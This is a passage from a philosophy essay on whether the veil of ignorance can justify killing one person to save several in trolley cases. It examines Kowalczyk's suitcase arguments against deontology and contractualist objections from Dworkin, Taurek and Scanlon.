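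*Names that contain multitudes* (Mahtani, 2024) advises policymakers to ask how they are picking people out and whether another way would change their decision. In a trolley case, you can work out the figures for people identified by name, then for people identified by place. If the results differ, the claim that everyone gains depends on thinking of people apart from the places they occupy. That is natural for workmen who drew lots for their places this morning, but much less so for a Beam Fitter, whose place was never in doubt.

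The argument is a weaker objection to Harsanyi's averages. In the table, toppling the suitcase leads to one death and leaving it leads to two, whichever set of descriptions you add up. Although someone who wants the option with the best average can therefore ignore the problem, it remains for anyone who wants to justify pushing by saying that it is in everyone's interest.

### A chooser with nothing left

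All these difficulties suggest hiding more from the chooser. The American political philosopher Michael Sandel objected that Rawls had already hidden too much. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), he argued that some of our loyalties and convictions are part of who we are. Without them, he argued, a chooser would lack the character she needs to deliberate at all, and she would be no freer or fairer. He also doubted that Rawls's parties make an agreement. The veil removes everything that distinguishes them, so they have nothing to bargain about, and one of them could do all the reasoning alone.

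The complaint about agreement is fair, but it doesn't matter much in Switch. All six people want the trolley turned because they all face the same odds, so the other five add no reason that the first hasn't already given. The complaint about character is more serious. Suppose again that the bystander's brother is on the side track. The usual reason for hiding this from the bystander is that it would bias him. Sandel could reply that if the bystander has to forget his brother before deciding, he leaves out one of the most important facts about his situation.

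A follower of Rawls can answer that the chooser still wants some things. Rawls's parties don't know what they want from life, but they know that they want primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan. In Switch, the chooser can likewise want to stay alive, since she will probably need to be alive to pursue whatever else she cares about. This answer works less well in the case of the five legs, because a person with no projects of her own can't say how much she would mind losing a leg. You could tell her how much the six people would mind, but then she would have to compare their lives, which brings back the problem with extended preferences.

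Rawls also denied that the veil depends on any theory of what a person really is. He called the original position a "device of representation" (quoted in Paulo and Pölzler) and described it as a thought experiment for clarifying our own views. In 1985 he compared entering it to playing Monopoly, which doesn't commit players to thinking they are landlords.

This seems a good reply to the charge that the veil rests on a false picture of the self. The bystander can pretend for a minute that he might be anyone on the tracks without ceasing to be a brother. But the answer he reaches in the exercise may differ from the one he reaches out of loyalty, and he needs some further reason to act on the first.

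## From a choice made in ignorance to an act against a known person

The political philosopher Brian Barry raised this difficulty in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He imagined someone who doubts that he must give up his own interests whenever other people would gain more than he loses. When told that he would have endorsed this principle behind a thin veil, he agrees and asks, "So what?" Kowalczyk, who quotes the passage, adds a similar complaint from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, "pretence in, pretence out".

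Suppose it would have been sensible to back a certain horse at yesterday's odds. If you didn't back it and it lost, you don't owe anyone the stake today. The man at the railing in Footbridge might likewise admit that he would have wanted the bystander to push if he hadn't known his own place, but he and the bystander both know it now.

Kowalczyk answers that sometimes people really don't know who is where, so nobody has to pretend to be ignorant. And if you rightly begin something in real ignorance, you may have to finish it after you learn who will die. Little further argument may then be needed to justify killing someone whose identity you knew all along.

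### Three suitcases, six views

Aye, Bea and Cee, the three people in suitcases, are behind a natural veil, which means their ignorance is real and everyone concerned shares it. In this opaque version, pushing the lever to topple the suitcase on the bridge cuts each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. In the transparent version, everyone knows Aye is on the bridge.

In the opaque version, whoever falls dies as a means of saving the others. You could therefore doubt that pushing is in everyone's interest, but the people in the suitcases would prefer you to leave the lever alone only if being used were more than twice as bad as being left to die. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, thinks being used makes little difference to the victim, and sorts the possible views by what they imply in the two versions.

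| View | Nobody knows who is on the bridge | Everyone knows it is Aye |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Hare | Push | Either |
| Setiya | Either | Don't push |
| Thomson in 1990 | Push | Don't push, unless it was once in everyone's interest |

Permissivism rejects deontic constraints, though a permissivist can still think that people needn't always do what is best. Ex-post deontology keeps the constraint on killing even when breaking it would improve everyone's chances. Kowalczyk calls this view orthodox deontology in the thesis version of the argument.

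Ex-ante deontology is an attractive compromise. Robert Nozick, who defended constraints in 1974, objected that a person used for others gets no "overbalancing good" in return. In the opaque version everyone gets a better chance of living in return, so his objection seems not to apply. The view also suits Barry, because it lets ignorance count only while it lasts.

Hare thinks your reasons become incomparable once you know who is on the bridge, and that a habit of not interfering is as good a way as any to decide between them. Kowalczyk replies that this turns a constraint into a tiebreaker. Most people who object to pushing Aye think it is wrong, which is a much stronger objection than having a habit of not doing it.

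Setiya is sure that you must not push in the transparent version. He argues that if you had to push in the opaque version, you would have to push in the transparent one too, so in the opaque version you may do either. He thinks that neither each person's interest in surviving nor their right to be free of unwanted interference outweighs the other. He adds that interfering is easier to justify when the person is a relative or close friend. Kowalczyk finds this hard to accept. Small children have little autonomy to respect, so it seems that you would have to topple a suitcase if it held one of three children, or one of three friends, but not if it held one of three adult strangers.

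Thomson allowed an exception to the ban on killing when two conditions hold. First, the person who will die and the people who will live must belong to a group whose members all once stood to gain from the policy of killing whoever turned out to be in the way. Second, nothing must have changed since then except that we now know who that person is. She applied this reasoning to the workmen who draw lots each morning. Strictly, an exception to a ban only permits the killing, but Kowalczyk reads her as holding that you should push. On Thomson's view, the answer to Barry is that a choice you would have made in ignorance does matter later, provided you really were ignorant.

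### Helping one person at a time

Hare defends pushing in the opaque version by breaking it into choices that each affect one person. In Kowalczyk's version of the example, a second track runs beside the first, with its own runaway trolley and footbridge. Three suitcases full of sand stand in the same places there as the three occupied suitcases on the first track. You have a button for each person. Aye's button moves him, without your seeing it, to the matching place beside or above the second track. Pressing any button also topples whatever is now on the second bridge, which stops the second trolley.

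If Aye was on the first track, he will be on the second track when the falling suitcase stops the trolley, so he will live. If he was on the first bridge, he will be on the second bridge and fall to his death. His button therefore cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and doesn't affect Bea or Cee.

| Buttons pressed | Aye's risk of death | Bea's risk | Cee's risk | Chance that one person's fall saves another |
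|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Aye's | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Aye's and Bea's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever in the original case. Hare thinks it is fine to do what has the best expected outcome for an individual when you are dealing only with that individual, and that several such acts can add up to an act that affects a group. He starts from the modest assumption that a minimally decent person treats an improvement in someone's welfare as a reason to prefer it, though not always a decisive one, according to a review of his 2013 book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

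Kowalczyk sees a gap in this argument. Suppose you know that if you press Aye's button you will go on to press the other two, and that otherwise you will press none. Then pressing it amounts to pushing the lever, and an ex-post deontologist will refuse. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* objects that an act can't become wrong because it will lead you to do more acts of the same innocent kind. But the deontologist disputes that the third press is innocent.

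The thesis closes the gap by making you choose once. One button moves Aye, a second moves Aye and Bea, and a third moves all three people. If you press nothing, Aye can complain that you could have helped him without making anyone worse off. If you press the first, Bea can make the same complaint and ask why you listened to Aye. If you press the third, nobody can make this complaint.

Setiya would object that we often have strong reasons not to interfere in people's lives, even for their own good. Kowalczyk answers that pulling someone out of a shallow pond doesn't diminish his autonomy, unless he jumped in on purpose. This comparison is slightly too favorable to Kowalczyk's view, because pulling someone out of a pond won't kill him and pressing Aye's button might. A better comparison is a risky operation on an unconscious patient who will probably die without it. Surgeons operate in such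 cases, and we don't usually think they have wronged the patients who die. If you could ask the people in the suitcases what they want, you should, but it isn't clear why their silence should count as a refusal.

A deontologist could instead point to the last column of the table. Pressing only Aye's button cannot make one person's death the means of saving another. With two buttons there is a 2/3 chance of this, and with three it is certain. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends theories with constraints against the charge that they give no satisfactory answer when an act might break one, so perhaps the deontologist can say that 2/3 is too high and stop after Aye. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism". Refusing to press Bea's button can't be for the sake of either woman, since Bea would gladly accept the risk of being used in return for a better chance of living, and Aye's chances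 stay the same.

This seems right about Bea. If she is on the bridge, pressing her button kills her, but sand would have stopped the second trolley without her, so her death isn't needed to save Aye. She dies because you took a gamble on her behalf and it went badly. If Aye is on the bridge, he was going to fall anyway, and her button puts her where his fall will save her. The same holds for Cee. Whoever dies after you press all three buttons dies because of the button you pressed for that person's own sake, which is very different from what the surgeon does in Transplant.

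Thomson has a principle that could help the deontologist here. In *The Realm of Rights*, she imagines a doorbell wired to a battery and to a man called Nicholas. Normally he has no claim that you leave your own doorbell alone, but he has one if ringing it would kill him. On this view, whoever is on the bridge has a claim against your pressing the button that will make them fall, though nobody knows who that person is. But this reasoning would also forbid you to press Aye's button when Aye is the only person it affects, since he might be on the bridge. It would forbid a risky operation too, whenever the patient would in fact die of it. If we let surgeons act on the odds, we can hardly require you to act on facts that nobody knows.

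The argument still needs a step to get from the buttons to the lever. Kowalczyk thinks it would be odd to help three people one at a time but refuse to help them all at once. The blog post adds a fourth button that lowers a stick onto the other three, pressing them all at once. It is hard to see how a deontologist could object to using the stick.

### Stopping the timer

The journal article also argues against deontologists who accept each button press but reject pressing all three. The argument uses the principle, here called the one-person principle, that if your choice affects exactly one person, you should do what gives that person the best prospects. Someone who accepts both this principle and ex-post deontology ends up ranking the options in a circle. Pressing Aye's button is better than pressing none, adding Bea's is better than pressing only Aye's, and adding Cee's is better still.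 But pressing none is better than pressing all three, because pressing all three is sure to kill someone.

To show that the circle does harm, Kowalczyk puts a timer in charge of the second track. You may stop it at any of four times:

- at 12:00, and nobody moves, but the survivor is mildly traumatised
- at 12:30, and all three move
- at 13:00, and Aye and Bea move
- at 13:30, and only Aye moves

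If you never stop the timer, nobody moves and there is no trauma. Reasoning backwards from the end, you would stop it at 13:30, because that helps Aye and affects nobody else. Knowing this at 13:00, you would stop it then instead, because that would move Bea as well and affect only her. For the same reason, you would stop it at 12:30 to help Cee. So at 12:00 you know that if you wait, you will move all three and kill one of them. An ex-post deontologist must stop the timer at once to prevent this. Two people die and the third is traumatised, whereas if the deontologist had walked away, two would have died and the third would have been fine.

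The argument assumes that you expect to do the right thing later if you have done the right thing so far. Deontologists could plan to ignore the timer throughout and stick to the plan, but then they must at some point refuse to help the only person their choice affects. I doubt that many would mind this less than the trauma. Still, refusing is more consistent for people who think the constraint holds whatever anyone's chances are, and they have to accept it if they keep that view.

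### When the suitcases open

Most people who are drawn to both versions will prefer ex-ante deontology, and Kowalczyk tests this view with a case in which the ignorance ends halfway through. It is 12:00, and the suitcases are closed. By 13:00 everyone will have looked out, and the trolley will arrive at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so it will only work if you start pushing now and continue until the trolley comes. If you stop at 13:00, the person on the bridge will see you, realise how close they came to a terrible death, and be mildly traumatised.

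At 12:00 pushing is in everyone's interest, so an ex-ante deontologist starts pushing. At 13:00 he sees that Aye is on the bridge. Pushing is no longer in Aye's interest, so he stops. Bea and Cee die, and Aye is left shaken for no reason. If the deontologist had gone home at noon, Bea and Cee would still have died, but Aye would have been fine. He could foresee at noon that the same thing would happen whoever turned out to be on the bridge. Hare's view and Setiya's both allow this sequence, though neither requires it.

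The obvious remedy is to think ahead. What Kowalczyk calls a sophisticated ex-ante deontologist asks at noon what he will do at 13:00. Since he knows he will stop then, he doesn't start.

But suppose the lever is well oiled and you have to stay until 13:00 anyway. You can push at noon, or wait and decide when you know who is where. Pushing at noon will mildly traumatise the two survivors, because they will spend an extra hour listening to screams from the third suitcase. The sophisticated deontologist knows that he won't push at 13:00, because by then he will be able to see his victim. So he pushes at noon, while pushing is still in everyone's interest. If he had waited an hour and then pushed, the same person would have died, but nobody would have been traumatised.

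The ex-ante deontologist might say that pushing at 13:00 was never open to him, since his conscience would have stopped him. Kowalczyk replies that nothing outside him would have. The deontologist also makes other people worse off in order to avoid learning something relevant. People sometimes have good reason to decide before they know. A teacher may mark exams without names on them, for example, because she thinks the names would bias her. But the deontologist can't treat seeing Aye as a source of bias, because he thinks it would show him that pushing is wrong.

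Hare's view has a similar problem. Suppose you would toss a coin at 13:00 to decide whether to push. Waiting then gives each person a 1/2 risk of death, compared with 1/3 if you push at noon, so all three will want you to push before you can see them. Hare says that when lives are at stake, your better-informed self won't necessarily give you the right advice. This may explain why you don't defer to that later self, but it seems a poor reason to prevent yourself from becoming better informed.

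Thomson's view avoids both problems. Kowalczyk calls it resolute, because someone who holds it carries on with a course of action that was once in everyone's interest. With the oiled lever, the best course at noon is to wait until 13:00 and then push, so you push at 13:00 even though you can see Aye by then.

He objects that the distant past now matters too much. Suppose that in 2020 Aye is on the bridge, with Bea and Cee on the track, and that in 1990 you foresaw the three would be in this position. If you didn't foresee which of them would be on the bridge, pushing was in everyone's interest in 1990 and you should push now, but if you did foresee it, you shouldn't. It is very hard to believe that Aye's life depends on what you foresaw in 1990. And if 1990 counts, it is unclear why earlier times shouldn't. In almost any footbridge case, there might have been a time when nobody could have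 known who would be on the bridge, so we could no longer trust our feeling that pushing is wrong.

A defender of Thomson could say that her case differs from your prediction in 1990 because her workmen all actually ran the risk each morning, and those who drew the safer places gained from it. What you knew thirty years ago didn't benefit Aye. This reply would rule out the 1990 example, but it wouldn't settle how far back a shared risk can lie, since all three people were once babies with no particular prospect of working on a railway.

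*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* goes further and says that resolute deontologists should all commit themselves now to consequentialism about killing and letting die, since this would improve everybody's prospects. But not everybody's prospects would improve. Thomson's Beam Fitters, who always work alone, would lose from the commitment, and heavy people who live near footbridges might too.

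The post also offers a new objection. Suppose you can't remember whether you once committed yourself to pushing when it was in everyone's interest. The death will be painful if you did and painless if you didn't. On the resolute view, you should push only if the death will be painful. The post argues that this is absurd, because an act that is better for some people and worse for nobody should be at least as much required. But promises work the same way. You ought to repay £10 you borrowed from a friend even if it means a long walk in the rain, but you don't have to give her £10 you never borrowed, even if she is standing next to you. Anyone who thinks the past can create duties has already rejected the post's principle.

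### From a coin toss to the veil

The thesis version contains a more general argument, which the article mentions only in a footnote. The argument moves from real ignorance to the veil in a few steps. In its example, only Aye and Bea are affected. At 13:00 someone will toss a fair coin, and you can then intervene or not. If you intervene after heads, Aye gains 3 and Bea loses 2; if you intervene after tails, Bea gains 3 and Aye loses 2. At noon you have four possible plans.

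| Plan | What Aye can expect | What Bea can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene either way | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Intervene only on heads | +1.5 | −1 |
| Intervene only on tails | −1 | +1.5 |
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 |

Kowalczyk then uses four premises:

1. Symmetry: whether you may impose a cost on one person to benefit another doesn't depend on who they are. This is meant to exclude the two plans that favour Aye or Bea.
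2. *Ex ante* Pareto: this excludes never intervening, because intervening either way gives both people better prospects. Only the first plan is left, so at noon it is the right one.
3. Dynamic consistency: if a plan is right when you make it, and you have made no mistake since, it is right to carry it out. So you must intervene after the coin lands, although you now know who will lose.
4. The irrelevance of past ignorance: if you may impose a cost on someone after a period of ignorance, you may do so without one. So you must intervene even if there was never a coin and you always knew that Bea would lose.

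The argument covers more people if a die replaces the coin. Each of the die's six numbers puts a different person at the railing in Footbridge and the other five on the track. Before the roll, each person has a 5/6 chance of living if you will push and a 1/6 chance if you won't. By the same steps, you must push after the roll, and you must also push if there was no roll. Kowalczyk calls the general rule the veil-of-ignorance principle: if everyone would prefer an equal chance of each place in one distribution to an equal chance of each place in another, you must bring about the first distribution.

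The argument does not settle the dispute over decision rules, because we still have to decide which gambles are in a person's interest. If you weigh chances by squaring them, as in Buchak's example, an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 2 is worth −2 + (1/2)² × 5 = −0.75, and Aye and Bea should both refuse it. Under this rule, the gain would have to be more than three times the loss for the argument to apply. When lives are weighed against lives, the choice of rule hardly matters, since a better chance of living is preferable under any such rule.

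The appeal to symmetry also skips a step. Suppose that after the coin lands you may either intervene or not, as Hare thinks when the people are known. Then you could intervene on heads but not on tails, even though you are permitted to do the same things to Aye as to Bea. To exclude this, you need the stronger half of the thesis's dynamic consistency principle, under which carrying out a forbidden plan is itself forbidden. Hare's view violates this half, because it allows you not to intervene after either result, but at noon a plan never to intervene was worse for both people.

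### Which premise to give up

Someone certain that it is wrong to push a known man off a bridge can conclude that one of the argument's premises is false, instead of accepting its conclusion. The views already described differ over which premise that is.

| View | What it rejects | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante deontology | Dynamic consistency | You start things you know you will abandon, and people suffer for it |
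| Sophisticated ex-ante deontology | *Ex ante* Pareto for whole plans | You act early, at other people's expense, to avoid learning who they are |
| Thomson's view in 1990 | The irrelevance of past ignorance | What people once didn't know can decide whether you may kill today |
| Ex-post deontology | *Ex ante* Pareto | You refuse what everyone in the suitcases would ask for |
| Hare's view | Dynamic consistency | Permitted steps can add up to a plan that was worse for everyone |
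| Setiya's view | *Ex ante* Pareto and dynamic consistency | You may start pushing the rusty lever but may not finish |

Symmetry also has opponents, and they needn't be deontologists. If Aye is your brother, you may think it permissible to intervene when he would gain and to stay out when he would lose. Such partiality is easy to accept in ordinary life, where most of us expect people to favour their families, but it means the argument works only for someone deciding among strangers.

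Ex-post deontologists have to attack the premise of *ex ante* Pareto. One reader of the blog post did so by denying that everyone gains in the opaque version, because the person on the bridge loses and you know which suitcase that person is in. This is Mahtani's puzzle about descriptions. It doesn't trouble Kowalczyk much. He expects logicians' solutions to similar puzzles about knowledge to work here, and he thinks a version of the principle that uses objective chances would avoid the puzzle anyway. He also describes a variant of the oiled lever in which a random mechanism shuffles the suitcases after noon. If you can commit yourself at noon, it isn't yet settled who will be on the bridge, so the description doesn't pick anyone out. Ex-post deontologists may still refuse to commit, but they can't say that they are protecting a particular person.

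That leaves them with a constraint that protects nobody in particular and that everybody it covers would rather not have. This is a real problem, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks. A deontologist may think that the constraint tells him what he must not do to people, and was never meant to improve their chances. He will find the timer and suitcase examples uncomfortable, but they don't show a contradiction in his view, as the rusty lever example nearly does for ex-ante deontology.

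He could also retreat to a weaker principle, and kill for everyone's benefit only when he knows the outcome and nobody ends up worse off. Kowalczyk argues that this principle is unstable too. In the thesis, you have six buttons and know what each will do. Under the first, Aye stays on the bridge, and Bea and Cee die. Under the second, Bea goes on the bridge and you topple her, so only she dies. Cee can complain if you choose the first, because the second is better for her and no worse for Bea, who would have died anyway. But under a third button, Bea goes on the bridge and you leave her there, so she lives and the other two die. A deontologist prefers this to toppling her. Aye can then make the same complaint Cee did, and ask you to put Cee on the bridge and topple her. Repeating these steps takes you through all six buttons and back to the first.

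In the article, the people change places every hour, and a deontologist who reasons ahead has to leave at the start, which traumatises Aye for nothing. He can avoid this by denying that the buttons can be compared two at a time. Toppling Bea harms her no further if the only alternative is the first button, but if the third is also available, she could have lived. A better alternative can make an option wrong, as Kamm said about killing a murderer you could have shot in the leg. The deontologist may then pick any of the three buttons that topple nobody. He still has to explain to Cee, or whoever else is on the track, why he would not save her by killing someone who was going to die anyway.

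### Replies from 2026

The May 2026 blog post declared that suitcases had defeated the deontologists, and many of its readers disagreed. Some complained that nobody ever knows precisely how the levers work and what each person's chances are while being unable to speak to anyone in the suitcases. One reply was that the examples are about an ideal reasoner who follows your principles, and that the same conflicts exist in messier cases, where they are easier to overlook. Kowalczyk claims more modestly that cases like his are at least more realistic than Harsanyi's disembodied spectators, and he mentions a survival lottery proposed for Allied bomber crews in the Second World War.

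Others defended rules against killing as a way for fallible people to keep their commitments, trust one another and resist their own excuses. The post's author agreed with most of this but called it a form of consequentialism. The deontologists he had in mind think it can be wrong to kill one person to save several even if you are certain that nothing else will go wrong. He is right that this is the view in question, and the defence would not help anyone who objects to pushing Aye for Aye's sake. It may still be a good reason for a bystander not to pull the lever in real life.

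A third reader offered a version of the trolley problem with seven friends, whom a mad scientist will assign at random to the tracks and the switch. If they can talk beforehand, they should agree that whoever gets the switch will turn the trolley toward the one friend on the side track. The reader then listed ways ordinary cases differ. People on the side track may have been more likely than others to end up there, so they might never have agreed. And praising people for turning trolleys may make more people willing to set up such situations. These points don't undermine the friends' agreement, but they are reasons not to assume that a similar agreement covers every bystander.

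Barry's doubter was asked to give up his own interests, whereas the person at the lever has so far had nothing to lose. If you are Bea in the coin case and the coin has landed heads, symmetry requires you to accept a loss of 2 so that Aye can gain 3. Many people would say that you may protect your own interests instead. Permissivism seems to allow this, because it drops constraints on harming others without requiring everyone to do what is best. But according to its summary on PhilArchive, Kowalczyk and Aidan Penn's *Opaque Options* (2024) argues that permissions to do less than the best can also conflict with the aim of justifying a choice to each person, both in single choices and in sequences of choices. If a bystander accepts the argument as a reason to push someone else, it may also apply to him when he is the one on the bridge.

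## Justifying the choice to the person who dies

Suppose the bystander in Switch has turned the trolley and has half a minute to explain himself to the workman on the side track. Contractualists think he owes the man an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that wrong acts are alike in that we can't justify them to other people. The bystander could say that the workman would have agreed behind the veil to turning the trolley, or that the workman had a good chance of being one of the five. If neither answer satisfies the workman, the bystander can still say that five deaths are worse than one.

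### "You would have agreed"

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and doesn't bind anybody. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you discovered that it was valuable. A court can't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have accepted that price on Monday.

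Hypothetical agreement to a rule may still point to a good reason for it. In another of Dworkin's examples, two people are playing poker when they find that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, the second player would certainly have accepted a rule that a hand is thrown in if the deck is short. But the first player's real argument is that the rule is fair and sensible, and that only somebody with a winning hand would deny it. Likewise, if there is a good reason to turn the trolley, the bystander should give the workman that reason.

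A defender of the veil could say that it only makes the workman set aside where he is standing, a fact he ought not to use. Dworkin replies to a similar defence of Rawls. Applied to Switch, his reply is that if it would be plainly unfair of the workman to object, the bystander can say so without a veil. If it wouldn't be plainly unfair, hiding the workman's place does more than remove a bad reason. It changes his interest from having the switch left alone to having it turned, and he can ask why an interest he doesn't have should count against him.

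Dworkin allowed that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding can defend giving him blood by saying that he would have agreed. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why by comparing two unconscious patients who would both have refused the blood if awake. One is terrified of needles, and the other is a Christian Scientist. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the first, but that treating the second is at least more troubling. The first patient may well wish to be rid of his fear, while the second patient's faith is part of who she is.

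Enoch concludes that consent protects two things. One is living by your deepest commitments, and here what you would have agreed to can sometimes stand in for actual consent. The other is having the last word on matters that are yours to decide. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. She doesn't threaten his deepest commitments, but she takes over a decision that belongs to him, and it doesn't help to say he would have decided differently in other circumstances.

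The workman is awake and presumably shouting at the bystander to stop. If the decision is his, he has refused, and what he would have said behind the veil is irrelevant. If it isn't his, because five other lives depend on it too, the bystander doesn't need his agreement, real or hypothetical. Nor does the veil reveal a deeper commitment beneath his refusal, as there might be when a patient who wants treatment refuses it out of a fear of needles. The workman wants to live behind the veil too, and would agree to the diversion there only because it improves his odds. If he had always insisted that everyone on his crew should share the risks equally, the bystander could appeal to something he actually believes, but not every workman believes this.

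Enoch also answers the complaint that hypothetical consent adds nothing to a justification because the reasons behind the consent already provide it. An unconscious patient might have agreed to a transfusion from fear of death, from love of life, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor needn't know which, because it may be enough that she would have agreed. This answer doesn't help the bystander much, because the veil leaves the chooser only one reason to agree, a better chance of living, and the man on the side track doesn't have that reason.

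Even real consent may be defective if people give it without knowing where they are. In *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem*, Pleasant discusses Hare's version of the suitcase case, which has five friends on the track and one on the bridge. Hare says that all six would tell you to push if you could phone them, because pushing improves everyone's chances. But if you could instead speak through the side of the suitcase on the bridge, you could tell the person inside where they were, still without knowing who they were, and they would probably say no. Pleasant argues that by phoning, you choose a way of asking that keeps the most important fact from the person you will kill.

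Pleasant compares this to a doctor with five patients who all need the same operation. It always works, except on people with a certain genetic disorder, for whom it works 75% of the time. One of the five has the disorder, and the doctor has forgotten which but could check the records. All five have said they will accept the operation if it is at least 95% likely to work. Without checking, the doctor tells them that one of them has the disorder. Each patient works out that their own chance of success is 95%, and they all agree to the operation.

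This is persuasive when someone could find out the facts, but less so when Pleasant extends it to hypothetical consent. He says that if you can't ask anyone, you should imagine how each friend would answer on learning that they were on the bridge. A surgeon who knows that a valuable operation will kill one patient in a hundred would then have to imagine telling the one who will die, and would never operate. The bystander in Switch can't use this objection, though, because the workman already knows where he is.

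### "You had a good chance"

In Thomson's Switch case, the workman never had a 5/6 chance of being one of the five. He was already on the side track when the bystander arrived, and nobody had drawn lots for places. Only an imaginary chooser who doesn't know which of the six people he is has that chance. Turning the trolley was not in the workman's interest as things turned out, and it was in his interest beforehand only if there was a time when he didn't know his place.

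The answer is better if people really ran a risk together. Class notes from Pomona College describe islanders who have bought a boat. It makes sense for them to tell the captain in advance to save the greatest number, because this maximises each person's chance of being saved. Suppose the captain later saves five people on the south shore and leaves one on the north. If everyone was equally likely to be on either shore, she can truthfully tell the one left behind that the rule had improved his chances too, and that he had helped to make it. But she couldn't say this to a lighthouse keeper who lives alone on the north shore, since he is in the same position as Thomson's Beam Fitters.

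The bystander could also give the workman a real chance by tossing a coin. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) discusses a case in which one patient needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug and five others need only a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side, though it isn't clear that he thought everyone must. In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley interprets him as relying on the principle that each person should have the greatest possible equal chance of survival.

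The table compares each person's actual chance of surviving in Switch with the survival chance of a chooser behind the veil, who could be any of the six.

| What the bystander does | The workman's real chance | Each of the five's real chance | The veiled chooser's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the trolley | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Draws one of six names and saves that person's track | 1/6 | 5/6 | 13/18 |
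| Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |

Giving the workman more of a real chance of living lowers the veiled chooser's own chance. If she cared only about survival, she would reject the coin toss, which lowers her chance of living from 5/6 to 1/2. But she might also care about fairness. If living is worth 1 to her and the fairness of the toss is worth *f*, the toss is worth 1/2 + *f*, so she would prefer it only if she valued its fairness more than a third as much as living (*f* > 1/3).

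Fairness could more reasonably decide the matter when the groups are almost the same size. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that numbers count, but that the value of tossing a coin may sometimes outweigh them, as with 1,000,000 people on one side and 1,000,001 on the other. Saving the larger group instead of tossing a coin improves a veiled chooser's chance of survival by only about one in four million, so even a slight preference for a fair toss would outweigh that gain.

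The workman can object that, whatever a chooser behind the veil would want, a coin toss would have given him an actual chance of surviving. The five can answer that his chance would have put their lives at risk, and that a coin toss leads to three deaths on average, while turning the trolley leads to one.

The coin also has a different effect in Switch than in Taurek's case. All six of Taurek's patients will die without the drug, so a coin gives each of them half a chance of living. The workman is safe unless the bystander throws the switch, so a coin would cut his chance of living from 1 to 1/2. Tossing a coin first doesn't make it right to kill him to save the five if doing so is otherwise wrong. If it isn't wrong, fairness still seems to give the bystander some reason to toss, but hardly enough to justify two extra deaths on average.

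### "The gain outweighs your loss"

The bystander may now stop appealing to the veil and say instead that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines someone saying this to the patient who needs the whole dose and who, in this version of the case, owns the drug. The patient responds by asking for whom it is worse.

His question expresses what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss the way it would if both fell to the same person. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, gives the example of parents deciding whether to move to the city, where their disabled child could be treated. If this is their only child, they can weigh the friends and countryside the child would lose against what the same child would gain. But if a second, healthy child would lose the friends and countryside, the parents can't decide just by checking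 whether the gains exceed the losses. Steuwer thinks it plausible that they may move even if the healthy child would lose somewhat more than the disabled child would gain.

Rawls made the idea famous by accusing utilitarians of treating everybody's desires as if they belonged to one person. The philosopher Thomas Nagel added that a terrible life somebody has to lead is different from one that is only a possibility. Even if it is rational to accept a small risk of slavery in return for a good chance of great luxury, it doesn't follow that we may set up a society in which a few people are slaves and the rest live in luxury.

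T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, made this objection to the veil itself in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He argued that we should test a principle's impartiality by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Someone behind the veil instead asks which principle is the best bet for her, and treats other people's lives as "just so many different possibilities". In Switch, the five want the bystander to turn the trolley and the workman doesn't. Behind the veil all six agree, but only because none of them knows whether he is the workman or one of the five.

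The two questions can have different answers. Suppose one arrangement gives 99 people 10 units of well-being each and the last person 1, while another gives everyone 9. The first has the higher average (9.91), so a chooser who is equally likely to be any of the 100 people and follows Harsanyi's decision rule prefers it. But the person with 1 can object that she loses 8 units so that each of the others can gain 1. Scanlon thinks such an objection may well be reasonable, and that pointing to the average doesn't answer it. In his view, the worst-off person's complaint doesn't always prevail, because it is weaker if her position is less bad or if helping her would burden someone else more.

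Scanlon still finds a use for the veil. We tend to take our own gains more seriously than other people's losses, and asking what we could accept without knowing our place can correct for this.

Utilitarians can reply that they know humanity isn't one big person. They can care about each of the five for his own sake, and count five separate reasons to turn the trolley and one not to. The separateness of persons doesn't obviously rule this out, and taking the idea too far leads to absurd results. Steuwer quotes C. S. Lewis, who observed that when two people have toothache nobody has a toothache twice as bad, and concluded that the world never contains more suffering than one person can feel. A student in the Pomona class made the natural reply to this sort of reasoning, which is that it's bad if one person dies in a fire and worse if the others don't get out either.

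The bystander can truthfully tell the workman that he gave the workman's death as much weight as anyone else's, and that five people would have had the same complaint if he had left the switch alone. This is probably the best justification he can offer, and he can give it without the veil of ignorance.

Steuwer thinks some veils respect the separateness of persons. For a veil to do this, the choosers must remain distinct people, and their self-interest can't be what makes a principle right, though it can help fill in the details of a principle that has other support. The veil also mustn't treat people's talents as a common pool that society may divide up.

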